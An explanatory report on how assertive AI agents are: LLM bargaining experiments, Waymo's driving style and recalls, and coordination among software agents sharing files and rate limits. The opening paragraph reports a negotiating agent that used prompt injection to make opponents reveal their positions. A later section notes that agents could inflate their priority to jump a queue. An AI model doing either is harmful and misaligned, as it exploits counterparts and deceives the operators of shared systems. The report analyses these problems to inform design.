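The agent that won the most for itself in the competition used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. This method would not work on people, and its counterparts' satisfaction was among the lowest 4% in the competition. An agent that follows instructions from anyone, including its opponent, is easy to exploit, however firm its own instructions are.

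An agent whose offers are often rejected is not necessarily too assertive. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and programs that used Bayesian reasoning in the same games. The Bayesian programs made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but still earned the most.

### Strong agents against weak ones

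In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller to compare nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the standard version, the seller made a product for 30 per unit and the buyer could resell it for 60, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The two had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Without a deal both got nothing, so neither side had a better fallback.

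Their power differed in patience instead. Each agent learned how quickly the deal would lose value for either side. In the standard theory of alternating offers, the party that makes the first offer gets

(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the total, where δ₁ is the fraction of its value that a deal keeps for that party from one round to the next, and δ₂ is the same for the other party. If both values are 0.9, the first party gets 53%. If its own value is 0.4 and the other's is still 0.9, it gets 16%, because it cannot afford to wait for a better offer.

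The language models responded strongly to these numbers. Among the conditions the researchers varied, patience accounted for 90% of the explained differences in how the models divided the gains. Liang and Xu point out that a company could instruct its agent to be as patient as it likes, whatever delay really costs the company. In the experiment, however, both sides knew the numbers were true. In a real market, the agent would have to persuade its opponent that it was patient, and an agent that was only pretending might hold out too long.

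The buyer's share of the gains also depended on which company made the model. When copies of a model bargained with each other, the buyer got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's high figure could reflect good buying or poor selling, but negotiations between different companies' models suggest poor selling. In those negotiations, Qwen's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, while Google's kept 48%.

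A stronger model had an advantage over a weaker one from the same company. When two copies of GPT-5.2 bargained, the buyer's share was 37.9%. It fell to 35.2% when the smaller GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer. Swapping the two models' roles raised the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points, so the smaller model lost about 3 points as a buyer and about 14 as a seller.

The weakest models sometimes conceded so much that they accepted a loss, even though every agent had instructions to refuse such deals. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations for the weakest group, which included the GPT-4o mini used in the competition. It happened in 0.6% for the middle group and never for the strongest.

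Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how stronger and weaker agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, versions of the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without checking back. The company ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

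Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was.

Some employees had asked their agents to bargain hard. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but mostly because these employees had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. This is consistent with the advantage of dominant agents in the competition, because a sentence or two about style is a weaker intervention than a whole set of instructions, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a market of 69 people.

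### Who pays, and do they notice?

If an agent sells a bicycle for $38 when it could have got $65, the bicycle's owner loses $27 and the buyer saves that amount. The employees in Anthropic's experiment mostly did not notice such losses. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The participants could compare all four runs, which ordinary customers can't do. But the runs also differed in what each person had bought and sold, so a few dollars' difference in price would be easy to miss.

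The employees were volunteers trading with colleagues, and small sums may not have mattered much to them. A company would have more reason to check, but it might have thousands of contracts, too many for anyone to read closely.

Sometimes an agent's concessions benefit nobody. The agents in the audit by Li and colleagues reached a deal in 96% of negotiations, but on average they left 20.5% of the possible joint value unclaimed. This was only slightly better than choosing at random among the packages both sides would accept, which would have left 24.1% unclaimed. Each negotiation included one issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, and in 77% of deals the agents failed to choose the best option on it. The transcripts looked cooperative, and a reader would have found no sign of the loss.

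A high rate of agreement and a satisfied counterpart are therefore both weak evidence that an agent is doing its job. The competition counted counterparts' satisfaction towards an agent's ranking, which makes sense if the parties will meet again. But a company that chooses its agents by such ratings may pick the ones that give away the most of its customers' money.

Contracts that would lose money are easy to catch, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects them, at least for weaker models. This check would not stop an agent from accepting a small profit when a larger one was available. Detecting that requires knowing what the agent could have achieved, which Anthropic found out by running the same market with different agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers a simulated market for such comparisons, in which agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and trade.

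Other markets could replace haggling with central rules that pair up participants, such as workers and employers, according to the preferences they report. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared such rules with free negotiation. The rules generally led to pairings that were more efficient and more stable, meaning that fewer participants would rather have been with each other than with the partners they got. Under two of the rules, the language models also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in similar experiments. Agents under central rules have less opportunity to give in to a forceful opponent. But the rules tested settle only who is paired with whom, so they would not have helped the owner of the bicycle get a better price.

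## How assertive should a self-driving car be?

A bargaining agent that gives in too easily gets its own client a worse deal, while a self-driving car that does so wastes its passenger's time and holds up the people behind it. If the car is too assertive, much of the harm falls on drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who never chose to deal with it. The company that writes the software also decides how assertive thousands of cars will be, so other people can learn what to expect from them and adapt.

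### The trouble with always yielding

For years, the taxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, were known for being polite. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that when a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign at the same time, the Waymo would let the other car go first. One regular passenger in San Francisco avoided taking Waymos downtown after she spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

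People can also take advantage of a polite car. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse crosswalks. A pedestrian who steps out today runs the risk that the driver is distracted or unwilling to stop. If self-driving cars always stop, that risk disappears and pedestrians can cross whenever they like. The model suggests that this would slow the cars on busy streets, though it could also make cities better for walking.

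With the payoffs from the gap, a car would need little assertiveness to prevent this, but prevention is a poor argument for assertiveness. The cyclist in the earlier example, who would lose 100 points in a collision, should ride on only if the car is more than 95% likely to yield. A car that drove on at random in 6% of encounters would therefore stop a self-interested cyclist from ever going first. To deter a car driver, whose threshold is 62%, it would have to drive on in more than 38% of encounters. Deterrence therefore works best on the people a collision would hurt most, and a program trained only to save time could learn to use it on them.

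Waiting delays the cars behind, but a collision delays them for much longer. Suppose three cars are queuing behind the driver at the gap, and each loses 2 points if he waits and 20 if he crashes. Adding their losses to his own raises his yield threshold from 62% to 85%. The queue is a good reason to go promptly when the other driver has clearly stopped, but not when the other driver might keep coming.

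Self-driving cars sometimes seem timid because they fail to understand other drivers. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) studied public videos of Waymos and of Teslas running the company's self-driving software. Some cars failed to yield, and some failed to go when someone had yielded to them. A car with a lower threshold for going would go more often when others yield, but it would also fail to yield more often. Better forecasts of what other drivers will do can reduce both errors.

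Cars also need a way to decide who goes first when the usual signals are missing. Waymo had to take its cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they could not cope without working traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

### "Confidently assertive"

In December 2025, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. The public benefits if cars stop blocking the road, but Waymo also has a commercial interest, because a car that waits less can carry more passengers.

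People noticed the difference. The passenger who had avoided Waymos downtown now takes them there, although she says they sometimes pass closer to other cars than a human driver would. Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. A man said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crosswalk.

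Only some of this behavior is assertive in the sense of pressing a claim against someone else. Going out of turn at a four-way stop takes another driver's turn, but an illegal U-turn may not inconvenience anyone, and signaling matters more when a car is going first than when it is yielding. Ludwick pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but also should not obstruct traffic, so Waymos now cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as people do. If the oncoming lane is empty, this hardly inconveniences other drivers.

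The man on the crosswalk is a harder case. The car had waited for him, and many human drivers would have set off just as early. But a pedestrian cannot tell whether the software is still tracking him, and accelerating early saves the passenger perhaps a second while making the car more likely to hit the pedestrian if he stumbles or turns back.

An assertive car can also shift the work of avoiding crashes onto others. If drivers learn that Waymos push into gaps, they will brake earlier, and Waymo's crash record may look good partly because other people have become more careful around its cars.

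These reports come from a few people, mostly in one city, and don't include rates from before and after the change, so they cannot show whether the cars became more dangerous.

When Bindley wrote, California police could not ticket a driverless car. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. Such a notice covers the U-turn, but not a car that startles a pedestrian without breaking a rule.

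### Police, school buses and closed lanes

A police officer holding back traffic is not another road user with a competing claim to the gap. Drivers have a duty to stop, however likely the officer is to get out of the way. The same is true of a school bus with its red lights flashing. Four of Waymo's recent recalls, which it carried out or plans to carry out through software updates, concern duties of this kind:

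| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway construction zones and kept driving at speed |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped after a police hand signal |

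The school-bus case shows how a car's prediction about other road users can override its duty to stay stopped. Waymo described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software included a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, the company released a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of no collisions but linked 12 citations to the fault.

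These cars broke the law because of a feature designed to make them defer, so making them more timid might not have helped. Waymo's fix instead put staying stopped for the bus ahead of keeping out of the way. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed, after many reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

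On May 18, 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told NHTSA that the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both (InsideEVs, *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*). Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

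Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the problem occurred again in the autumn, citing new recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Three Waymos entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

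The next day, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video in which the Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. Officers then closed the gap, and the car went back into line.

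Edging forward to see how others respond can be a sensible way to settle an ambiguous merge, but here the officers had already decided who should wait. The video cannot show whether the software recognised them as police. If it mistook the patrol cars for ordinary traffic, it might have predicted, probably correctly, that they would avoid hitting the car, but that would not have given the car permission to pass.

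Starting November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and that the traffic-break incident had contributed to the decision (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. It covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

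Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" and that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, according to a statement quoted in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026). On November 19, it filed the two recalls. According to Claims Journal, the company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes but had finished the update for manually controlled intersections on November 6. The intersection recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

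When a police officer orders a car to stop, it should stay stopped until the officer releases it, even if it loses sight of the officer. Hogan raises the problem of someone who is not a police officer waving a car through a red light. Software could reasonably require stronger evidence to obey a signal to go than a signal to stop, because wrongly stopping usually does less harm. The drawback is that anyone could hold up the car by raising a hand.

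To enforce these duties, it is safer to rule out forbidden actions, such as ignoring an officer, before the car compares payoffs than to set a huge penalty for them. If a clash at the gap carried a penalty of 1,000 points instead of 10, the yield threshold would rise to 99.5%, but a car that was 99.9% sure the officer would move aside would still go.

Such a rule works only if the software recognises the situation and gives priority to the right duty. "When in doubt, stop" is not enough, because sometimes the car must move, for example to let an ambulance through. Sierra Daily News reports that California's new regulations also let emergency officials close an area temporarily, and self-driving cars already inside must leave. Torchinsky notes that stopping on a freeway can itself be dangerous.

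The recalls are therefore weak evidence about whether Waymo made its cars too assertive in ordinary traffic. Waymo attributed the school-bus and construction-zone failures to bad predictions, wrong priorities and failures of recognition, which could also affect a timid car. Still, an assertive style could make a failure of recognition worse, because a car that readily drives around obstacles may try to drive around a police car that it mistakes for an obstacle.

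### Waymo's crash record

Waymo (2026) analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June 2026, and compared its cars' crashes with benchmarks for human drivers. It counted every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault. The cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

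Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. That implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so the company cannot improve them by blaming other drivers.

The cars' safety record seems to have improved as they became more assertive. In December 2025, Bindley reported 100 million driverless miles and a 91% reduction in crashes with serious injuries. If the 91% covered those 100 million miles, and the later total includes them and uses the same benchmark, the reduction over the additional 170 million miles was about 97%. The new style is therefore unlikely to have caused a large rise in serious crashes.

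Assertive driving could still have caused some extra crashes while better sensors or forecasts prevented a larger number. Waymo released other software changes over the same period, and the mix of roads and conditions may also have changed. To separate these effects, Waymo would have to compare two driving styles in otherwise identical cars, assigned at random to similar trips.

Crash totals also leave out much of what people dislike about assertive driving. They include a pedestrian who jumps back or a driver who brakes hard only if someone gets hurt. They would also leave out the closed-lane incidents, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries. Driving at speed past construction workers is dangerous even if the car never hits one, and the DMV acted without waiting for a crash.

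A good average safety record also doesn't excuse a self-driving car from its duties. When Waymo's safety board was deciding on the school-bus recall, it looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and it still recalled the software.

### Right of way is given, not taken

Another way to limit assertiveness is to forbid moves that are safe only if someone else reacts in an emergency. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed rules of this kind in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One is that right of way is given, not taken. A car with priority can normally expect others to yield, but if another car doesn't, for example because it runs a red light, the car with priority must brake if that would prevent a crash.

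To apply the rule, the software has to work out whether the other car can still stop. The model makes a cautious assumption, that the other car may accelerate at a rate a during a response time ρ before it brakes at a rate b. From a speed v, it then travels

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

before it stops. Suppose the other car is approaching at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s². It needs about 20 metres. If it is 30 metres from the crossing point, it can still yield, so the self-driving car can claim its turn. If it is only 18 metres away and has not slowed, the self-driving car should hold back, even if it has priority.

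The designer can still make the car more or less assertive by choosing different numbers. If the designer assumes that the other driver will brake at 6 m/s², the stopping distance drops to about 15 metres. A car 18 metres away then counts as able to stop, so the self-driving car can go ahead and make the other driver brake harder.

A car that can always back out in time has less to lose from trying to go first. If it loses only 3 points from the delay when there is a clash at the gap, its yield threshold is 17%, as low as the lorry driver's. But a driver who knows that the car will back out has a reason to keep going, so the rule prevents collisions but still lets drivers exploit the car. The rule also doesn't settle who should go first where neither side has clear priority, so a car could obey it there and still make everyone else wait.

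### Driving styles that riders choose

Some researchers want to let passengers set the style. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, built a system that learns from a driver's habits and responds to remarks such as "I'm late for work". They collected data from 30 people driving in a simulator, then trained the system further with a reward of the form

w_s · safety + w_e · efficiency + w_c · comfort.

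A language model sets the three weights based on the rider's instruction and the traffic situation. An aggressive instruction raises both the car's target speed and the weight on efficiency. Wang and colleagues report that the system adapted to these instructions in simulation while maintaining safety.

The reward has no separate term for other people's lost time. At the gap, a rider who chooses a style that makes the car go first instead of second gains 7 points, and the other driver loses 7. Riders who give up nothing by choosing the aggressive setting have a strong incentive to choose it, but if both cars at the gap use it, they may collide. A rider who is late for work has a good reason to hurry, but the other driver may be late too and cannot communicate this to the first rider's car.

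Riders could be allowed to choose settings that mainly affect themselves, such as how smoothly the car accelerates. The threshold for claiming a contested gap affects other people, so there is a stronger case for the company or a regulator to set it for everyone.

The same applies to the safety limit. Wang and colleagues measure safety by time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Two vehicles that are 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have a time to collision of two seconds, which is safe under a limit of 1.5 seconds but not under a limit of three. In *Drive My Way*, the limit depends on the rider's instruction, so a rider can change how much danger the car is allowed to pose to people outside it.

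## Who should yield when software agents share files, tools and computing capacity?

When software agents compete for files, tools or computing time, the environment can often determine which goes first. A file system can block a write, for example, whereas nothing on a street physically stops two cars from entering the same gap.

Suppose two coding agents are working on the same program. Agent A holds parser.py and needs tests.py, while agent B holds tests.py and needs parser.py. This can go wrong in four ways:

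| Failure | What the agents do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Each keeps its file and waits for the other's | Neither finishes |
| Livelock | Both release their files, then both try again at the same moment | Both stay busy, but neither finishes |
| Starvation | B gives way every time | Only A finishes |
| Overwriting | Both edit the same file without waiting | The later version erases the earlier one |

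Agents can also spoil each other's work without editing the same file. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that uses one of them. Meanwhile, another agent renames the function, so the new code doesn't work. A language model may spend minutes thinking about an action that takes milliseconds, which leaves time for such changes. This delay also increases the drawbacks of the usual remedies.

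### Locks and random back-off

A lock lets only one agent at a time change a file, which prevents agents from overwriting each other's changes. The agent has to hold the lock from when it reads the file until it finishes writing. *Atomix* (2026) points out that locking each tool call separately leaves the planning between calls unprotected, while locking everything for a whole task delays unrelated work.

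Agents can instead work without locks, check for conflicts at the end and redo the work if they find one. Suppose waiting for a lock would take an agent 3 minutes and redoing its work would take 10. Going ahead is better if the chance of a conflict is below 30%. The other agent must therefore be more than 70% likely to leave the file alone, which is a yield threshold like the one at the gap.

Locks prevent overwriting but make deadlock possible. One solution is a fixed order, in which every agent must lock parser.py before tests.py. The agent that gets parser.py can then finish, because the other isn't holding anything it needs. However, agents often discover which files they need only as they work, so they can't always follow the order.

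Blocked agents can also release what they hold and try again later. If two agents both wait exactly two seconds, they will collide again, so each should wait for a random time, chosen from a range that doubles after each collision. Engineers call this exponential back-off with jitter. If each agent picks one of two time slots after the first collision, one of four after the second and one of eight after the third, the chance that they pick the same slot all three times is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or about 1.6%.

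*ContinuityBench* (2026) shows why the randomness matters. When one provider of a language model failed, 100 callers switched to another that might accept only 15 requests a minute. With a fixed two-second wait between retries, the callers kept retrying at the same time and the backlog never cleared. Exponential back-off with jitter fixed this. Back-off doesn't add capacity, though, so a provider with that limit would still need almost seven minutes to serve 100 requests.

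Back-off can also be unfair. An agent that has lost several times waits longer before its next attempt than a newcomer does, so the agent that has waited longest may keep losing.

### Letting the older agent win

Database designers solved this problem by using age to decide who yields. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis (1978, reprinted 2009), in *System Level Concurrency Control for Distributed Database Systems*, proposed two rules. Each task gets a timestamp when it starts, and the rules compare timestamps whenever one task wants something that another holds:

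| Rule | An older agent wants a younger one's file | A younger agent wants an older one's file |
|---|---|---|
| Wait-die | The older agent waits | The younger agent aborts and restarts |
| Wound-wait | The younger agent aborts and the older one takes the file | The younger agent waits |

Suppose A started at 10:00 and B at 10:05. Under wait-die, A waits if it asks for tests.py. If B asks for parser.py, B aborts, undoes its changes and releases tests.py, so A can finish. Under wound-wait, B waits if it asks for parser.py. If A asks for tests.py, the system aborts B and gives A the file.

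Neither rule allows deadlock. Agents wait only for younger agents under wait-die and only for older ones under wound-wait, so a chain of waiting agents can't loop back to its start.

To prevent starvation, B must keep its original timestamp when it restarts. Suppose it restarts at 10:12, just after agent C, which started at 10:08, takes parser.py. With a new timestamp of 10:12, B would be younger than C and have to abort again under wait-die. This could repeat indefinitely, each time with an agent that started before B's latest restart. With its original timestamp of 10:05, B is older than C, so it waits and then gets the file. Agents that start later are also younger than B, so B becomes the oldest once the agents older than it finish, and neither rule aborts the oldest agent.

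Age works here as a convention, like arrival order at the gap, except that the system records who was first, so the agents can't disagree about it. An abort can still waste many minutes of a language-model agent's work, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### Priority levels and priority inversion

A task's age doesn't show how important it is, so many systems also use priority levels. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) present a scheduler of the same name for agents that share access to a language model. It has four priority levels, from low to critical. Within each level, it orders tasks by expected length, shortest first, and then by age, oldest first. Under such a scheme, a steady stream of critical tasks could keep low-priority ones from ever running, unless a task's priority rises as it waits.

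Strict priority can also delay the most important task, a problem known as priority inversion. Suppose a low-priority agent has locked a settings file and needs two more minutes of computing time to finish. A critical agent needs the file and waits. A normal-priority agent then arrives with a 30-minute task that doesn't involve the file. If only one agent can run at a time, the scheduler picks the normal-priority agent over the low-priority one, and the critical agent waits 32 minutes instead of two.

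The scheduler has correctly ranked the two agents that can run, but it doesn't account for the critical agent's need for the file that the lower-ranked one holds. The standard remedy, priority inheritance, gives the low-priority agent the critical agent's priority until it releases the file. Tests of language-model agents have focused on deadlock, conflicting edits and rate limits, so it is unclear how often priority inversion affects these agents.

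### Language models at the dining table

The dining philosophers problem is a classic test for deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all of them pick up the fork on their left and hold on to it, nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested groups of five copies of the same language model on the dining philosophers problem. When all five acted at once without communicating, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Philosophers that chose their actions at random reached deadlock only 13% of the time. Copies of one model tend to reason alike and reach for forks at the same time, which random choices make less likely.

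The researchers then changed the instructions or the communication for Gemini:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Told to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Told to wait sometimes before picking up a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Told which fork to pick up first, based on seat number | 0% | 0.73 |

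The seating rule worked best. Even-numbered philosophers reached for the fork on their right first and odd-numbered philosophers for the one on their left, so some neighbours competed for the same fork before either held one, and the loser wasn't blocking anyone. With one round of messages, the agents learned each other's plans but had no chance to agree on new ones. Three rounds gave them that chance but required four to five times as many calls to the model.

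Agents also failed by waiting too much. Having the philosophers act one at a time prevented deadlock for most models, but groups of Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs. They waited in about 36% of their actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, and often held one fork without getting the second or putting the first down.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), shows that avoiding deadlock is a poor measure of success. Deadlock rates were 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 24B's rate was 17%, but its philosophers never ate. It still scored 0.83, close to the best model's 0.87, because the scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals.

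Each of these rates comes from only 20 or 30 runs, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The effect of the instructions on Gemini is large enough to be convincing, but the ranking of the models is unconvincing.

### Conflicts over code and rate limits

Tests closer to real work suggest that agents need to know about each other's plans before they start. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared three arrangements in nine scripted scenarios. Uncoordinated agents produced 13 merge conflicts, in which two agents' edits to a file could not be combined automatically. Warning agents about conflicts reduced the number only to 12, because agents working at the same time were warned after they had made their edits. Scheduling the work in advance eliminated the conflicts, even when 32 agents had to rewrite the same file. Because the scenarios were scripted,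 this test doesn't show how well language models would respond to a timely warning.

Edits can also merge without conflicts and still not work together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) found this by running hidden tests on the merged code. File locks would not prevent the problem if the edits were in different files.

A shared record of who is doing what can prevent a simpler kind of waste, in which agents duplicate each other's work. Sarkar (2026) built one for coding agents in *Before the Pull Request*. With it, the share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled. The record also revealed cases of lock starvation, where an agent keeps waiting for access to something that others have locked. These cases are easy to miss from the finished code alone.

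The safeguards themselves can cause starvation. In one test in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), an editing agent and a reviewing agent worked on the same material. Both locking and checking for conflicts at the end discarded the reviewer's change in every session. Keeping the reviewer's original timestamp would help only if the system let the reviewer try again.

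The best evidence on rate limits from real agents is a single incident. Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 Claude Code agents through one account, and three failed after using about 45,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each. They believe all 11 agents would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart.

They then tested HiveMind with simulated agents and a simulated provider. With ten or more agents, 72–100% failed without HiveMind and 0–18% failed with it. The simulated agents gave up after the first error they couldn't recover from, so the failure rate without HiveMind is higher than it would be for agents that retry. Retrying was the most important part of HiveMind. In one scenario, 82% of agents still failed when HiveMind limited how many requests ran at once but didn't retry failed ones.

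### A rule or the agent's own judgement?

A rule that the environment enforces works even if the agents come from different companies, and no agent can avoid it by arguing. But the rule may treat trivial conflicts like serious ones. An agent that has searched a whole project has technically read every file in it, so a strict system may block or restart the agent when someone adds a line to a log.

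An agent can often see that such a change is harmless. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines this judgement with a fixed order. It ranks the agents at launch but lets them all work at once. When an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has read, the system notifies the lower-ranked agent. That agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.

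In one case, agent A was repairing services that ran a faulty version of some software, while agent B was making a trial copy of one of those services. B read the version before A corrected it, and A listed the services before B's copy existed. Without coordination, both agents reported success, but B's copy still had the fault. A more capable model would have made the same mistake, because each step was correct given what the agent could see. A notification let B correct its copy in about 6 seconds, whereas starting again took about 29 seconds.

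The researchers ran ten pairs of conflicting tasks ten times each:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Tokens compared with one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Locks, with an abort after deadlock | 1.04 times | More |
| Check at the end and redo | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| Fixed rank and notifications | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Only 13% of runs without coordination ended correctly. In five of the 100 runs with ranks and notifications, an agent misjudged whether a change mattered. That error rate may be acceptable for a draft document but not for a payment, so CoAgent holds back irreversible actions until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

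Agents that rely on judgement without a fixed rank can end up responding to each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 16, and one agent must set x to half of y while the other must set y to half of x. If each responds to the other's changes, x becomes 8, y becomes 4, x becomes 2, and so on. With a fixed rank, the first agent sets x to 8, the second sets y to 4, and both stop.

A rule written into an agent's instructions is less certain to hold than one the environment enforces. Yang and colleagues call the guarantees from such prompts "limited and brittle". Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs with the seating rule, but that result is still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%.

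### When agents exaggerate their urgency

Priority levels work only if they are accurate. If agents can set their own level without penalty, each has a reason to call its task critical. Once they all do, a queue like HiveMind's can only rank them by its other criteria, and a short, trivial task goes ahead of a long, urgent one. System timestamps are harder to fake, though an agent could still start tasks early to gain seniority.

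The owner of the system can set the priority levels instead, or make agents pay for priority. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the next slot is worth 8 credits to agent A and 5 to agent B. If both bid honestly, A gets it for 5. If B exaggerates and bids 10, it wins but pays 8 for something worth 5. That loss discourages exaggeration only if credits are scarce.

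Agents may not bid honestly even when honesty is their best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions of this type with each of two models. One model always bid exactly what the item was worth to it, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials. The second model's bids were still close enough that the item always went to the bidder who valued it most.

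### What A2A and MCP specify

The two main standards for connecting agents let whoever uses them decide which agent has priority. A2A, which Google introduced, covers communication between agents, and MCP, which Anthropic introduced, connects agents to tools.

According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an A2A message has fields for its content, sender and related tasks, but none for priority. The Agentic AI Foundation doesn't list priority among the parts of an A2A task either. A sender can add a priority to the free-form metadata, but the recipient may not understand or believe it. Companies could agree on an extension that defines priority levels, and A2A lets an agent require its clients to follow an extension.

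A request to use a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contains the tool's name and arguments, with no standard way to mark the request as urgent. MCP's *mcp_types* does have a field called "priority", but it rates how important a piece of data is, from 0 for optional to 1 for effectively required. The operator of a shared tool therefore has to choose a rule for which agent goes first, and agents from other companies may not know the rule.

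## When is yielding to the stronger party an unfair norm?

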